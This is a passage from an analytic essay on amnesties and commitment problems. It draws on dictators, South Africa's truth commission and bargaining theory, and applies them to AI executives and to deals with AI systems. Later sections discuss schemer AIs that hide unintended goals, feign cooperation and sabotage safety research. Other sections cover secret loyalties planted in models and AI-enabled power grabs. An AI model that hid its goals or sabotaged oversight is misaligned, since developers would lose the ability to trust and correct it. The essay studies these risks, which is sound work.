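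Alexandre Debs, a political scientist, used the same concern to explain why military dictatorships often turn quickly into democracies. In *Living by the Sword and Dying by the Sword?* (2016), he argues that a general who has lost office is still an expert in violence and could use that skill to come back. He can promise not to, but a new dictator has little reason to believe him and may kill him to be safe. Democracies choose their leaders by election, where skill in violence counts for much less, so an elected successor has less to fear from a retired general. Chicago Policy Review's *What Makes Military Dictators Transition Out of Dictatorships?* gives his figures for 1946–2004:

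| What came next | Military dictators killed | Other dictators killed |
|---|---|---|
| Another dictator | 28 of 203 (14%) | 21 of 275 (8%) |
| A democracy | 0 of 51 | 0 of 45 |

If democracies had killed former military dictators at the same rate as new dictators did, about seven of the 51 would have been killed. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for why none were. A better explanation is selection, because generals who could negotiate an orderly return to elections were probably in less danger to begin with, and those who expected a democracy to hang them would have avoided creating one.

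The table also counts only deaths. General Gregorio Álvarez of Uruguay, one of Debs's examples of a dictator who made way for democracy, left office in 1985. A Uruguayan court convicted him of murder in 2009, and he died in 2016 while serving his sentence. Democracy may remove most of a military ruler's risk of being shot by his successor but add a risk of prosecution, possibly decades later. The data stop in 2004, so they mostly describe rulers who decided whether to make way for democracy before trials of former leaders became common.

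### From dictators to AI leaders

No study has measured fear of punishment among the people who run AI companies or government AI projects. Kokotajlo's account of leaders who fear a trial is a prediction, and the studies of dictators can only suggest whether it is plausible.

The head of an AI company most resembles a personalist ruler, because a chief executive who hands over control of a powerful AI system has no party that might win the next election and no officer corps to protect him. His company may survive, but its new managers would have good reasons to blame him for whatever went wrong. If Escribà-Folch and Wright are right about what protects former rulers, he should be among the people most affected by the threat of prosecution.

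This evidence is harder to apply to officials with exclusive access to advanced AI. A cabinet secretary usually belongs to a party that could return to government within a few years, which offers some of the protection that a ruling party gives its dictator. But the party offers this protection only if it is willing to defend what the secretary did. If an official kept the project secret from colleagues, they might rather see him on trial than share the blame.

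Leaders in a struggle over advanced AI could be even more exposed to personal punishment than a dictator. A ruler accused of a massacre can say that his soldiers exceeded their orders, and prosecutors may need years to prove otherwise. If AI systems carried out the orders, there might be few subordinates to blame, and the systems may have recorded exactly what the leaders asked for.

The differences between AI leaders and these rulers are at least as important as the similarities. AI leaders have not presided over atrocities, and Krcmaric found that leaders without atrocities kept going into exile at about the same rate after 1998. Read literally, his study places a reckless chief executive in the group whose behaviour did not change. The study may still be relevant more loosely, because it compares people who have something to fear from a court with people who do not. An executive who misled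 regulators has something to fear from a domestic court, but he would face a much shorter sentence than a ruler responsible for thousands of deaths, so he has less reason to attempt a power grab.

An executive in a country with independent courts would have lawyers, a public trial and a right of appeal, which protect him from a vengeful successor far better than anything Gaddafi could have expected from the rebels. They would reassure him less if he knew he was guilty, because a court that works well is more likely to convict him. A dictator who fears being lynched therefore needs a different promise from an executive who fears a fair trial, and nearly all of the evidence comes from people closer to the dictator's position.

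Wealth also makes it easier for an AI executive to give up power. A dictator's fortune often depends on his control of the state, and his successors can seize whatever he leaves in the country. A founder keeps his shares after he resigns, unless a court seizes them or the state nationalises the company. He could be rich and free after leaving office, a better prospect than most dictators have. This is a reason to expect ordinary AI executives to need less reassurance than the studies suggest, though wealth would not help an executive who expects to spend the rest of his life in prison.

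Debs's argument suggests that a new government may fear a former AI chief whatever he did as leader, for the same reason that a new dictator fears a retired general: he might still be able to take power. He might have kept a copy of the company's best model, or built into the model one of the secret loyalties that Forethought describes, and the government might have no way to check. It would then have a reason to detain him even if it had sincerely promised not to. Democracy makes retired generals less threatening because violence seldom wins elections. It may offer less protection against a former AI chief, because a very persuasive AI system could help him win them.

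## What a promise should forgive

If fear of a trial keeps some people in power, a government can remove that fear by forgiving what they did. Critics object that forgiveness rewards wrongdoing, encourages the next power grab and denies victims justice. The strength of these objections depends on which acts the promise covers and what the recipients must do in return. The evidence comes from amnesties for soldiers, police and rebels, so everything below about AI executives is an inference from political science and law.

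### Unfairness to everyone else

An executive who endangered millions could go free because he might do even more harm if he felt cornered. An ordinary offender, such as someone who robs a shop, can't bargain this way and goes to prison. A competitor who lost business by following the rules would get nothing.

South Africa's amnesty for political crimes of the apartheid era produced an even stranger result, because it was open only to people who had committed an offence. The final report of the Truth and Reconciliation Commission (2003), which ran the scheme, describes groups of prisoners convicted over the same incident who applied together. Those who admitted guilt went free, while those who said they were innocent stayed in prison, even when the courts seemed to have convicted them wrongly.

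Defenders of amnesty reply that the realistic alternative is often a failed trial. Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired the commission, argues in the foreword that criminal trials would most likely have ended in acquittals, because the only witnesses were fellow conspirators. His example is Wouter Basson, who ran the apartheid army's chemical and biological warfare programme. According to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch's *Truth and Justice* (2003), prosecutors called nearly 200 witnesses over thirty months, but the judge acquitted Basson.

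This reply is weaker for AI. If a company's systems recorded what its leaders asked for, prosecutors may have a strong case, so a government that forgives the leaders may be giving up a likely conviction. It would have to justify that by the power grab it expects the promise to prevent.

### What victims lose

Relatives of murdered activists challenged South Africa's amnesty in the Constitutional Court, which unanimously upheld it and told victims to look to the state for reparations. A chapter of reflections in the Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* concedes that successful amnesty applicants got immunity at once, while victims had to wait for Parliament to decide on payments. The commission had proposed about 2.9 billion rand, but in 2001 the government said it would set aside 800 million.

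The South African law made this worse by cancelling civil claims along with criminal charges. A promise to an AI executive could spare him prison but let the people he harmed sue him and his company. He would value that promise less, but it could still work. In the earlier example, he would still retire even if paying damages halved the value of a safe retirement.

Some reckless decisions may have harmed nobody. An executive who trained a dangerous system that never escaped put the public at risk, but no family would lose its chance to be heard in court if the government forgave him. The objection to forgiving him is much stronger if people died.

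### The next power grab

Moral hazard is economists' term for people taking more risks when they expect someone else to bear the consequences. The moral hazard objection to an amnesty is that anyone who sees it may expect another and so take more risks.

The same executive might believe the government's promise and value a failed coup at −100, but suspect that if he tried and failed, the government would forgive him again to restore calm, an outcome he values at −20. If he puts the chance of this at *a*, failure is worth −100 + 80*a* to him, and trying at even odds is worth 40*a*. Retirement is worth 20, so trying is better for him when *a* is above one half, and the original promise stops him only if he thinks a second amnesty is less likely than not.

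Expected forgiveness also affects earlier decisions. Suppose another executive would gain 15 by hiding a dangerous test result, but faces an even chance of a trial in which he would lose 40. His expected loss is 20, so he reports the result. If he thinks there is more than a 25% chance that an amnesty will come before the trial, he hides it. Forgiving people who have already done wrong eases Krcmaric's justice dilemma, but the prospect of forgiveness encourages this kind of concealment.

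The usual remedy is a cut-off date, which limits the amnesty to acts committed before the government announced it. A date in the future would let people break the law without punishment until then. South Africa's interim constitution ruled out any cut-off after 5 December 1993, the day negotiators reached their final agreement. According to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, the date was meant to deter people from disrupting the coming election by force. Parliament later amended the constitution to move the date to 10 May 1994, because many of those who had continued the violence had since agreed to take part in democracy. The change extended the amnesty to some of the people the earlier date was meant to deter, for the same reason that had justified the original amnesty.

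Demands for more leniency followed. In 2002 President Thabo Mbeki pardoned 33 prisoners, at least some of whom had applied for amnesty and failed. A former head of the apartheid-era army said that the governing party had agreed to an extended amnesty for soldiers. Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch argued that abusers learn from repeated extensions that they can avoid responsibility indefinitely.

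Argentina's experience shows that people forgiven for a revolt may revolt again, as critics of amnesty predict. In 1989 President Carlos Menem pardoned officers who had led army uprisings against the elected government. One of them, Mohamed Alí Seineldín, led another uprising in December 1990. A court gave him a life sentence, and a later president pardoned him in 2003. Aldo Rico, another of the officers Menem pardoned, went into electoral politics instead.

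A cut-off date is probably more believable if it marks an event that cannot recur. South Africa used the inauguration of its first democratic president, which could happen only once. For AI, the date could be when the first law requiring companies to disclose dangerous test results takes effect. Only people who acted before then could say that the rules were unclear. A frightened government might still forgive a later plotter, but he would have one less argument for forgiveness.

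### What South Africa asked for in return

A conditional amnesty protects only people who meet its terms. In South Africa, the outgoing National Party wanted a general amnesty, which the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, resisted. The closing passage of the interim constitution cited "a need for reparation but not for retaliation" and promised amnesty for political offences, but it left the terms to a later parliament. The security forces therefore let an elected government take over in 1994 before anyone knew what their members would have to do to get amnesty.

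The 1995 law set these terms:

- The applicant had to be a person, since organisations could not apply, and had to admit an act that was a crime or civil wrong.
- The act had to fall between 1 March 1960 and the cut-off date.
- It had to have a political objective. The Amnesty Committee, the part of the commission that decided applications, considered the motive, the gravity of the act, the target, any orders and whether the act was proportionate. Personal malice ruled an applicant out, and so did personal gain, except for police informers.
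- The applicant had to disclose every relevant fact about the incident, including other people's roles. The law did not require remorse.

Amnesty applications for killings, abductions and torture required a public hearing where victims could testify. If the committee refused amnesty, prosecutors could not use the application, or anything they discovered through it, as evidence. Without this protection, applicants would have been giving prosecutors a confession to use against them.

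The disclosure rule required applicants to tell the truth only about incidents they chose to raise, so they could confess to what investigators were likely to find and keep quiet about the rest. The committee blamed the wording of the law but accepted that criticism of this gap was "serious and substantial".

The committee received 7,115 applications and decided 5,489 of them without a hearing. By June 2001 it had granted amnesty to 1,160 people, according to Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, or about 16% of applicants. USIP's *Truth Commission* (1995) gives a widely quoted lower figure of 849, which is probably an interim count, since Peace Accords Matrix's *Amnesty* records 568 grants by December 1999. About 65% of applications came from people already in custody, and many prisoners tried to pass off ordinary robberies as political acts, so the low success rate does not mean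 that the scheme was harsh on officials who feared a trial.

Officials came forward when they thought the alternative was prison. In August 1996 a court convicted Eugene de Kock, who had commanded a secret police death squad, of six murders and 83 other crimes. He then named others and applied for amnesty, and many security police applied partly because they feared being prosecuted next. Two months later the trial of a former defence minister and several senior officers ended without a conviction, and few soldiers applied. Soldiers may also have doubted that the amnesty would cover crimes committed in neighbouring countries.

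A deadline also helped. The Los Angeles Times' *Deadline in S. Africa Spurs Amnesty Pleas* reported at least 1,200 amnesty applications in the final days before one closing date. Only a handful of applicants came from the former white government.

### What happened to those who were refused

Anyone who did not get amnesty was supposed to be prosecuted. In 2003 the government passed more than 300 unresolved cases to the National Prosecuting Authority, and most made no progress. *Justice Suspended in South Africa* (Thomas, 2026) reports former chief prosecutors' testimony to a judicial inquiry, the Khampepe Commission. Silas Ramaite testified that the justice minister told him in 2004 to halt the investigations. His successor, Vusi Pikoli, wrote to the minister in 2007 that other agencies expected no prosecutions and expected him to "play along". Mbeki suspended Pikoli that year, when Pikoli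 was also preparing to charge the national police commissioner with corruption.

Mbeki denies interfering. *The NPA should take full responsibility for failing TRC victims and families* (Sokutu, 2026) reports that he blames the prosecutors. But they had already admitted in a 2019 court case that politicians interfered. *Batohi, former NDPP, accepts political interference took place before her term* (Unfinished TRC, 2026) reports that a former head of the prosecuting authority confirmed this in testimony. The inquiry also heard about a 2021 statement by F. W. de Klerk, the last apartheid-era president, that prosecutors suspended these cases because of "an informal agreement" between ANC leaders and former operatives of the old government (Unfinished TRC, 2026). If he was right, an unwritten second amnesty with no conditions followed the written one.

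The delay has made trials harder to hold. Daily Maverick (2026) reported that the head of the prosecutors' unit for these cases described missing police files and reluctant suspects, and that the inquiry heard about the hacking of investigators' phones. The inquiry has until 31 March 2027 to finish and must report by 31 May, according to SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026).

An officer who ignored the offer in 1997 has therefore usually done at least as well as one who confessed on national television. Future offenders may conclude that they should let the deadline pass. An AI executive would have the same reason to stay silent unless he expected prosecutors to pursue anyone who turned down such an offer.

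### What amnesties did elsewhere

South Africa is one case, and its transition might have succeeded or failed for many other reasons. *Behind Bars and Bargains* (Dancy, Marchesi and colleagues, 2019) examined 111 democratic transitions in 89 countries between 1970 and 2010. Governments prosecuted at least one official of the old regime in 66 of these transitions, passed at least one amnesty for such officials in 41, and did both in 28.

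Countries with worse abuses may be more likely to hold trials, which would make trials look harmful. To address this, Dancy and colleagues followed changes within each country after its transition and gave more weight to comparisons between cases matched on factors such as their earlier human rights record. They found little sign that trials led to more mass killing of civilians in the short term.

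Over the longer term, trials and amnesties seemed to help in different ways:

| Measure after the transition | Associated change on a scale of 0 to 8 |
|---|---|
| Ten prosecutions | About 0.3 better protection from torture, killing, disappearance and political imprisonment |
| Ten guilty verdicts | About 0.6 better protection from the same abuses |
| One additional amnesty | About 0.14 better protection of civil and political rights, such as free speech and voting |

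These changes are small compared with the effect of a civil war, which lowered the score for protection from torture and killing by about 1.4 points. Amnesties on their own had no clear relationship with that score. In a version of the model that allowed trials and amnesties to affect each other, the coefficients imply that each amnesty reduced the benefit of a prosecution by about a sixth. This fits the idea that amnesties weaken deterrence, though Dancy and colleagues describe the effect as very small.

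The study is mildly reassuring about moral hazard. If amnesties strongly encouraged abuse, torture and killing should have become more common after them. But the study did not measure coups. It also covered only countries where the old rulers had already given way, so it cannot show whether amnesties persuaded any of them to leave. It counted repeated amnesties, which 13 of 34 countries passed. Argentina passed eight between 1983 and 1990, but several of these filled gaps in earlier laws about the same dictatorship, which is less dangerous than forgiving new crimes.

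Some evidence from civil wars suggests that rebels are more likely to seek amnesty at home when they risk arrest abroad. Many rebel groups keep bases in foreign countries, where courts have become more willing to arrest them. In civil wars between 1946 and 2014, a group with foreign bases had an estimated 9% chance of getting an amnesty for serious crimes if the conflict ended before 1998, and about 28% if it ended later. For groups without foreign bases, the chance fell from about 18% to 6%. Groups with foreign bases were also more likely to get amnesty at home when the ICC was more active in the country sheltering them.

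The same threat can explain both this result and Krcmaric's seemingly opposite finding about rulers. The risk of arrest abroad discourages a ruler from leaving office, but it also deprives rebels of refuge, which makes an amnesty at home more attractive to them. These are correlations, and they show who got amnesties, not whether the amnesties ended wars. For AI, they suggest that a promise would appeal most to someone who is already losing his protection. An executive who still controls the country's most powerful system is in the ruler's position.

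### Limits in international law

Treaties limit what governments may forgive. *Ratification and Human Rights Prosecutions* (Dancy and Sikkink, 2012) lists treaties that call for individuals to stand trial, including the Genocide Convention, the Convention against Torture and the treaty that created the ICC. These treaties cover a narrow set of grave crimes. A domestic amnesty does not bind the ICC, but a government that granted one may refuse to hand suspects over.

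The best-known ruling against an amnesty is *Barrios Altos v. Peru*, which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights decided in 2001. In 1991 a military death squad killed 15 people at a party in Barrios Altos, a neighbourhood of Lima. Four years later, while President Alberto Fujimori was still in power, Peru's congress passed an amnesty that ended the investigation. The court held that such laws violated the American Convention on Human Rights and had no legal effect. In 2009 a Peruvian court convicted Fujimori over the massacre and other crimes. A year later the Inter-American Court applied similar reasoning to Brazil's 1979 amnesty.

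Neither judgment would stop a government from forgiving most of what Kokotajlo's leaders fear being tried for, since training a dangerous model and misleading a regulator are not torture or murder. The United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, has also never ratified the American Convention. But the Peruvian case is a warning about self-amnesty, a law that rulers pass to protect themselves. If the leaders of a secret AI project used their influence over the government to write their own immunity before handing over control, their successors would have good reason to ignore it. A promise made by those successors would deserve more respect.

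### Which AI offences to forgive

South Africa's test for amnesty would be the wrong one for AI. South Africa forgave people who acted for a political cause and excluded those who acted for personal gain. By that standard, an executive who hid a test result to protect his share price would be excluded, while one who planned a coup because he sincerely thought his country needed saving might be forgiven. A promise meant to prevent power grabs should generally forgive the concealment and exclude the coup plot.

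| Act | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|
| Reckless development before the cut-off date | Forgive if the person hands over control and discloses what the systems can do |
| Past concealment of a dangerous result | Forgive if the person discloses it by a deadline, before investigators find it |
| Planting a secret loyalty in an AI system | Prosecute whoever ordered it, but forgive a subordinate who exposes it before anyone uses it |
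| Attempted coup | Prosecute the leaders, but forgive accomplices who help to stop it |

Forgiving recklessness and concealment gives people with something to hide a reason to stop and disclose it, which lets others fix the danger. A secret loyalty is different because it is preparation for taking power. An executive who expected forgiveness could plant one, use it if his odds of taking power looked good, and confess otherwise.

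But refusing to forgive secret loyalties has a serious drawback, because it discourages people from confessing to them. Suppose a chief executive planted one two years ago and now regrets it. If confessing means life in prison, he has a strong reason to leave it in place, and outsiders may never find it. The public might be much safer if he confessed and went free. A shorter sentence for a full confession may be the best compromise, because it rewards disclosure but still makes planting a loyalty not worth the risk. How short the sentence should be depends on how likely investigators are to find the loyalty without his help, which nobody knows.

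The disclosure rule would also have to be stricter than South Africa's. A leader who reveals one hidden loyalty but keeps another has given up nothing important, and neither has one who surrenders his passwords but keeps a copy of the model. An amnesty for AI leaders should require them to disclose every hidden loyalty, copy and means of access they know about, and should lapse if they leave any out.

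Timing matters more than it did in South Africa, because an executive's chances of seizing power may rise with each new model. So a government would do better to make the offer early, with a short deadline, than to wait until the executive is sure he can win.

### Accomplices who change sides

Forgiving followers but not leaders may encourage later lawbreaking, although it seems fair because followers usually have less choice. Political scientists Tiberiu Dragu and Mattias Polborn, whom Dancy and colleagues quote, argue that officials are more likely to carry out illegal orders if they expect an amnesty afterwards. Leaders who know this have less reason to obey the law. Argentina's 1987 law protecting lower-level officials who had followed orders could have led later officials to believe that obedience was safe.

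A standing offer to defectors avoids this problem. The government would promise in advance not to prosecute anyone who reports a plot before it succeeds, and would prosecute those who kept quiet. Each accomplice would then have to worry that someone else might report first. Competition authorities use the same method against price-fixing cartels, and in the United States only the first company to confess can get full immunity.

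How much the offer helps depends on how many people the plot needs. As an invented example, suppose each accomplice independently has a 0.5% chance of reporting the plot, and the offer raises this to 2%. With 100 accomplices, the chance that at least one reports it rises from 39% to 87%. With five, it rises only from 2.5% to about 10%.

An AI-enabled coup may still need people at the beginning. Engineers might have to help plant a secret loyalty in a model, and security staff might notice unusual access to it. A standing offer would be most useful while companies still rely on these people. Once AI systems pass the loyalty on by themselves, there may be no human accomplices left to accept the offer.

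## Why such promises are hard to believe

A government could choose the right acts to forgive and still not be believed. The executive in the earlier example retired only if he thought the government was at least 50% likely to keep its word. He has to judge this before he gives up control, but the government decides whether to keep its word only after he has done so.

Suppose the government promises not to prosecute the man who runs the country's most capable AI system if he hands it over. While he has the system, the government has good reason to treat him well, because he could refuse or try to seize power. Once he hands it over, the government has everything it wanted from the deal, and he has only the legal defenses of a private citizen. A trial might be popular, and he has nothing left to withhold if the government breaks its promise. He can foresee this, so he may keep the system, even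 though both sides would have preferred the deal to a fight.

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A promise is a credible commitment if others expect the promiser to keep it, either because keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes or because breaking it will be impossible. The officials who make the offer may be sincere, but the executive needs to know what they or their successors will want in five years.

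Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, applied this reasoning to rulers who negotiate their own departure. A regime and its opponents can both gain from a peaceful transition, but no court enforces a political deal. If the ruler expects the next government to punish him once it has power, he won't agree to leave. Asylum abroad can help, but the host country may also have a reason to break its word. Sutter thought military governments were in a stronger position, because an army that returns to barracks can intervene again if civilians break the deal. For an executive at an AI company, the nearest equivalent would be to keep a secret copy of the system, but that is the first thing a government would want him to give up.

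### How a deal that suits both sides falls apart

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should nearly always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argued that rational states sometimes fight anyway, partly because they bluff about their strength and resolve. But he also showed that they may fight even when they agree about the odds and understand each other perfectly, if one side is growing stronger and can't bind itself not to use that strength later. The declining side may fight because, in Fearon's words, it "fears the peace it will have to accept", even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

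An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. The executive's side, A, and the government's side, B, are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of two periods, such as control of the AI system this year and next. If they fight now, A wins both prizes with probability 0.7, and each side loses 0.1 per period from the fighting. A can expect 2 × 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.2 and B can expect 2 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. Fighting wastes 0.4 of the 2 available, so both sides would do better with a settlement that gave A 1.3 and B 0.7.

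A can get at most 1 in the first period, so this settlement requires B to give A at least 0.3 in the second. But by then A's chance of winning a fight will have fallen to 0.15. Fighting would bring A only 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.05, so B can offer 0.05 and A will accept. Even if B gives A the entire first prize, A ends up with 1.05, which is less than the 1.2 it can expect from fighting now.

| Outcome | A gets | B gets | Total |
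|---|---|---|---|
| They fight now | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Settlement both would prefer | 1.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Best deal A can count on: all of the first prize, 0.05 of the second | 1.05 | 0.95 | 2.0 |

B suffers from its own freedom to break the promise. If it could tie its hands, it would get 0.7 instead of 0.4.

The 0.05 depends on assuming that B can dictate terms in the second period. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the most a side in B's position can credibly promise is whatever remains after subtracting what it could get by fighting. In the second period, B could get 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75 by fighting, so it would concede up to 0.25 to avoid a fight. If A could be sure of getting all of that, its total would be 1.25 and it would narrowly prefer peace. But if A's chance of winning fell to 0.05, B would concede no more than 0.15, and A would fight now however well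 it expected to bargain later.

Powell showed that deals break down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. He found this mechanism behind preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over strategic territory, and in other theorists' models of coups, democratic transitions and long civil wars. It should also apply to a struggle between a company and a government, although none of these models describes one.

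The deal itself can also cause the shift. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Soviet Union then invaded. The executive's AI system resembles the islands because conceding it would itself weaken him.

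Handing over the AI in stages might help. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that affects their military strength. The states never fight if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, but they may fight if one concession, such as a mountain pass, changes those odds a lot. An executive could give up computing power a little at a time, but the trained AI model is more like the pass, because anyone with a complete copy can run it.

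Fearon made a similar argument in 1998 about ethnic minorities in newly independent states. The new government may promise to treat a minority fairly, but its army and police will be much stronger in a few years, so the minority may decide to fight for secession while it still can. Serbs in Croatia rebelled around the time of independence in 1991, when Croatia had hardly any army. In August 1995 a much stronger Croatian army retook most of their territory, and most of the Serbs there fled. This does not prove that Croatia would have mistreated them if they had not rebelled, because four years of war had changed what both sides wanted.

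Evidence from other civil wars suggests the problem is common. In *Committing to Peace*, Barbara Walter found that combatants often compromise on the issues they are fighting over. She argues that their negotiations still frequently fail because carrying out the agreement would expose one side to exploitation, and neither side can credibly promise not to take advantage.

### When rulers leave without much of a promise

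Some rulers step down even though nobody can guarantee their safety. The political scientist Barbara Geddes studied 163 authoritarian regimes for *What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (1999). She argues that for army officers "there is life after democracy", because most can return to the barracks with their careers intact, and nervous civilian governments often raise their pay. The friends and relatives around a personal dictator usually have no other livelihood, so they have a stronger reason to cling to the regime.

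Military regimes in her data lasted about 9 years on average, compared with about 15 for personal dictatorships. About 31% of transitions from military rule led to stable democracies, compared with 16% of those from personal dictatorships. Military regimes tended to be in richer countries, which explains part, but not all, of the difference in outcomes.

An AI company may contain both kinds of people. Most of its engineers could easily find other jobs, so they might need little reassurance to stop supporting a power grab. The few people who made the secret decisions are closer to a dictator's inner circle, even if they are too rich to worry about making a living.

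Geddes doubted that formal pacts between elites had done much good. They were rare, attempts to form them usually failed, and they seemed to need well-organised parties that could make their own factions keep a bargain. She thought researchers overrated pacts because they studied only the ones that lasted. Hardly anyone studied the Honduran pact of 1971, for example, which ended in a coup the next year.

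Guarantees to outgoing rulers may have sped up some transitions, she thought, but they seemed less important in hindsight. No new democracy had prosecuted more than a few people, with or without an amnesty. South Korea's military had seemed unusually successful, yet the country punished its former military rulers more severely than did most countries whose departing rulers were weak.

But Geddes wrote in the summer of 1998, a few months before Pinochet's arrest. Many trials, including that of Uruguay's General Álvarez, had not yet taken place. Her evidence also shows how governments treated former rulers, whereas a ruler decides whether to leave based on how he expects to be treated. If he overestimated the danger, a believable promise could still have changed his mind.

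In Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, communist rulers gave up power to opponents who could have punished them, and the opponents kept their promises of amnesty. Nalepa argues in *Captured Commitments* that they did so because they did not know how many of their own members had secretly worked for the communist police, and investigating the past might have embarrassed them as much as the old regime.

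An AI executive might have similar insurance if his records showed that ministers had approved the risks he took. But the records would protect him only while their approval stayed secret. AI investigators who could find out what he did could probably also find out who approved it, and once the public knew, the ministers would have less reason to spare him.

### Four ways a promise can fail

So far the danger has been that B simply takes advantage of its new strength. An actual promise to an executive could fail in four ways, some of which would defeat even an honest government:

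- *The promiser changes its mind.* A government may no longer need the executive's goodwill, or its aims may change as its power grows. Before 1914, Fearon suggests, Russia might have wanted to reassure Austria and Germany by promising not to push too hard in the Balkans. But a stronger Russia would have been drawn to push anyway, so the promise was hardly worth proposing.
- *A successor never agreed to it.* Powell lists "the inability of one Congress to bind another" among the reasons bargains break down. The next president may even have won office by promising to put the executive on trial.
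- *A third party punishes instead.* Chile's own amnesty law was still in force when British police arrested Pinochet on a Spanish warrant. An AI executive could face a state prosecutor, a foreign court or a lawsuit from someone his system harmed. Albertus and Menaldo (2014) note that the spread of human rights prosecutions has made it especially likely that former rulers will face punishment after a promise of safety.
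- *The promise erodes by degrees.* The government never charges the executive, but it audits his taxes, revokes his security clearance, narrows the definition of the acts it forgave and then charges him under the new definition. In Fearon's model of small concessions, the stronger side makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the other side would rather accept it than fight. There is no war, but the weaker side keeps losing ground.

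A president with a perfect record of honesty can reliably remove only the first of the four dangers. Suppose the executive thinks each danger has a 10% chance of happening, independently of the others. He would then give the promise about a 66% chance of surviving all four. In the earlier example, that would be enough for him to retire if the worst he faced was the trial he already feared. If a broken promise would be as bad for him as a failed coup, he would need a chance of about 83%.

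The dangers also differ in how soon they appear. He would know within months if the government had lied, but a successor or a foreign court might act against him when he was seventy. Years of good treatment might show him that the original promiser was honest, but he would learn much less from them about a successor he had never met.

### What advanced AI adds

Advanced AI could make the shift in power larger and faster. Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes three reasons in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* More data and computing power make AI systems predictably better. Some abilities appear suddenly after a period of little progress. AI systems can also help build better ones, which may accelerate progress. Goldstein draws on historians of war who think fast shifts are especially dangerous, because the declining side has less time to find allies, build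 up its own strength or reach an agreement.

He is writing about a conflict between humans and AI systems, but the same jumps in capability would affect any group of people whose power came from AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, a post on LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to states racing towards superintelligence. It suggests that commitment problems are an important reason one state might attack before a rival reached it.

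AI could also shrink the most that a government can credibly promise. In the two-period example, the limit of 0.25 was the sum of A's chance of winning a later fight, 0.15, and what B would lose by fighting it, 0.1. A retired executive facing a government with superintelligent AI might have almost no chance of winning, and the government might lose almost nothing by punishing him. Both numbers, and therefore the limit, would then be close to zero. If he could still win today with probability 0.7, an offer of everything now and nothing later would be worth 1 to him, less than the 1.2 from fighting.

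Promisers often keep their word because they will need people to trust them again. In the example, B gains up to 0.25 by breaking its promise to give 0.3 and offering 0.05 instead. B would keep the promise if a reputation for honesty were worth more than that in later deals. Similarly, a government that may one day need to persuade another general to give up power has a reason not to punish the last one who did.

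Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to show where this stops working. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a duel. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. Expecting to meet many times doesn't help, because a dead man cannot retaliate. Similarly, a government with a decisive strategic advantage might never again need to persuade an opponent to give up power. The government's wish to look trustworthy would give little protection to an executive who surrendered the last system capable of resisting it.

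The executive could be less pessimistic if the new government were that strong, because it would have little to fear from him in retirement and would lose little by leaving him alone. Debs's new dictators killed deposed generals partly because the generals might return to power. If superintelligent AI made such a return impossible, that motive would disappear, but revenge and public anger would remain. The executive would have to judge how much these mattered to people whose circumstances had changed completely.

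### Promises to AI systems

Humans may also want to make promises to AI systems, and the same difficulties arise. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, considers an AI that secretly has goals its developers did not intend and pretends to cooperate. This AI is "early", meaning it has at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it expects more capable systems to replace it soon. Its developers offer to donate money to a foundation that will further its interests if it reveals its true goals, stops sabotaging safety research and reports any security holes it knows about.

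The AI has to keep its side of the deal first. Once it has confessed, the company knows what it wanted to know and could retrain or delete the AI without keeping its promise. By default the AI will forget the negotiation, while the company can keep a record of everything the AI gave away. The AI can't sue, because it is not a legal person. It may also suspect the offer is a test, since developers often tell AI systems things that aren't true and sometimes train them on invented facts. Redwood Research adds that humans have a history of breaking promises, and that many people may dismiss the idea that an AI's interests matter.

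The company could compensate for this doubt by offering more. An AI that saw only a one in four chance of payment would need four times the reward. But an offer that seems too generous is itself suspicious, so Redwood Research looks for ways to make payment more certain:

- A foundation could hold the money, with trustees whose legal duty is to represent the AI. The AI would then mainly have to trust the trustees instead of the company.
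- The money could stay in escrow until investigators with better tools can check whether the AI kept its side of the deal.
- Companies could start with small deals and pay immediately when an AI's behaviour visibly improves, which would build a record that later systems could learn about.
- Companies could agree never to lie to an AI when a special marker that only they can produce appears in its instructions.

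Redwood Research is "tentatively optimistic" that humans can make such promises credible enough. Its proposals suit these AI systems better than a fallen executive, because trustees could hold his pension but could not secure his freedom in the same way. AI companies also keep training new models and would want some of those to accept deals too, which gives them a reason to care about their reputation that a government with a decisive strategic advantage might lack.

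In these deals humans are still the stronger side. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine how long a relationship that benefits both humans and AI can last as AI becomes the stronger side.

In the model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. An AI that does not care about humans gives them something only because it needs what they supply or because they could damage it if bargaining failed. It has reason to leave them as well off as they were before AI only if these two kinds of leverage together exceed the share they need for that. Suppose humans need 10% of the resources. If the AI would lose 5% of its output without their help and they could destroy another 2%, their leverage totals 7%, so the AI has no reason to leave them enough.

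Mohseni then adds a second period. After the first, humans can either halt the transition to a more capable and independent AI and keep their existing bargain, or let it proceed and bargain again with a stronger AI. They halt if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even when some division of the larger gains would have been better for both sides. The AI could prevent these wasteful halts if it could commit in advance to the humans' later share. The humans correspond to A in the two-period example, and the AI to B.

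Mohseni concludes that a device for binding the AI is most likely to work if humans create it while they still have leverage. The AI may later be clever enough to defeat the device, and the terms will reflect each side's strength at the time of the agreement. Mohseni infers this timing informally from the model, which does not test any particular device.

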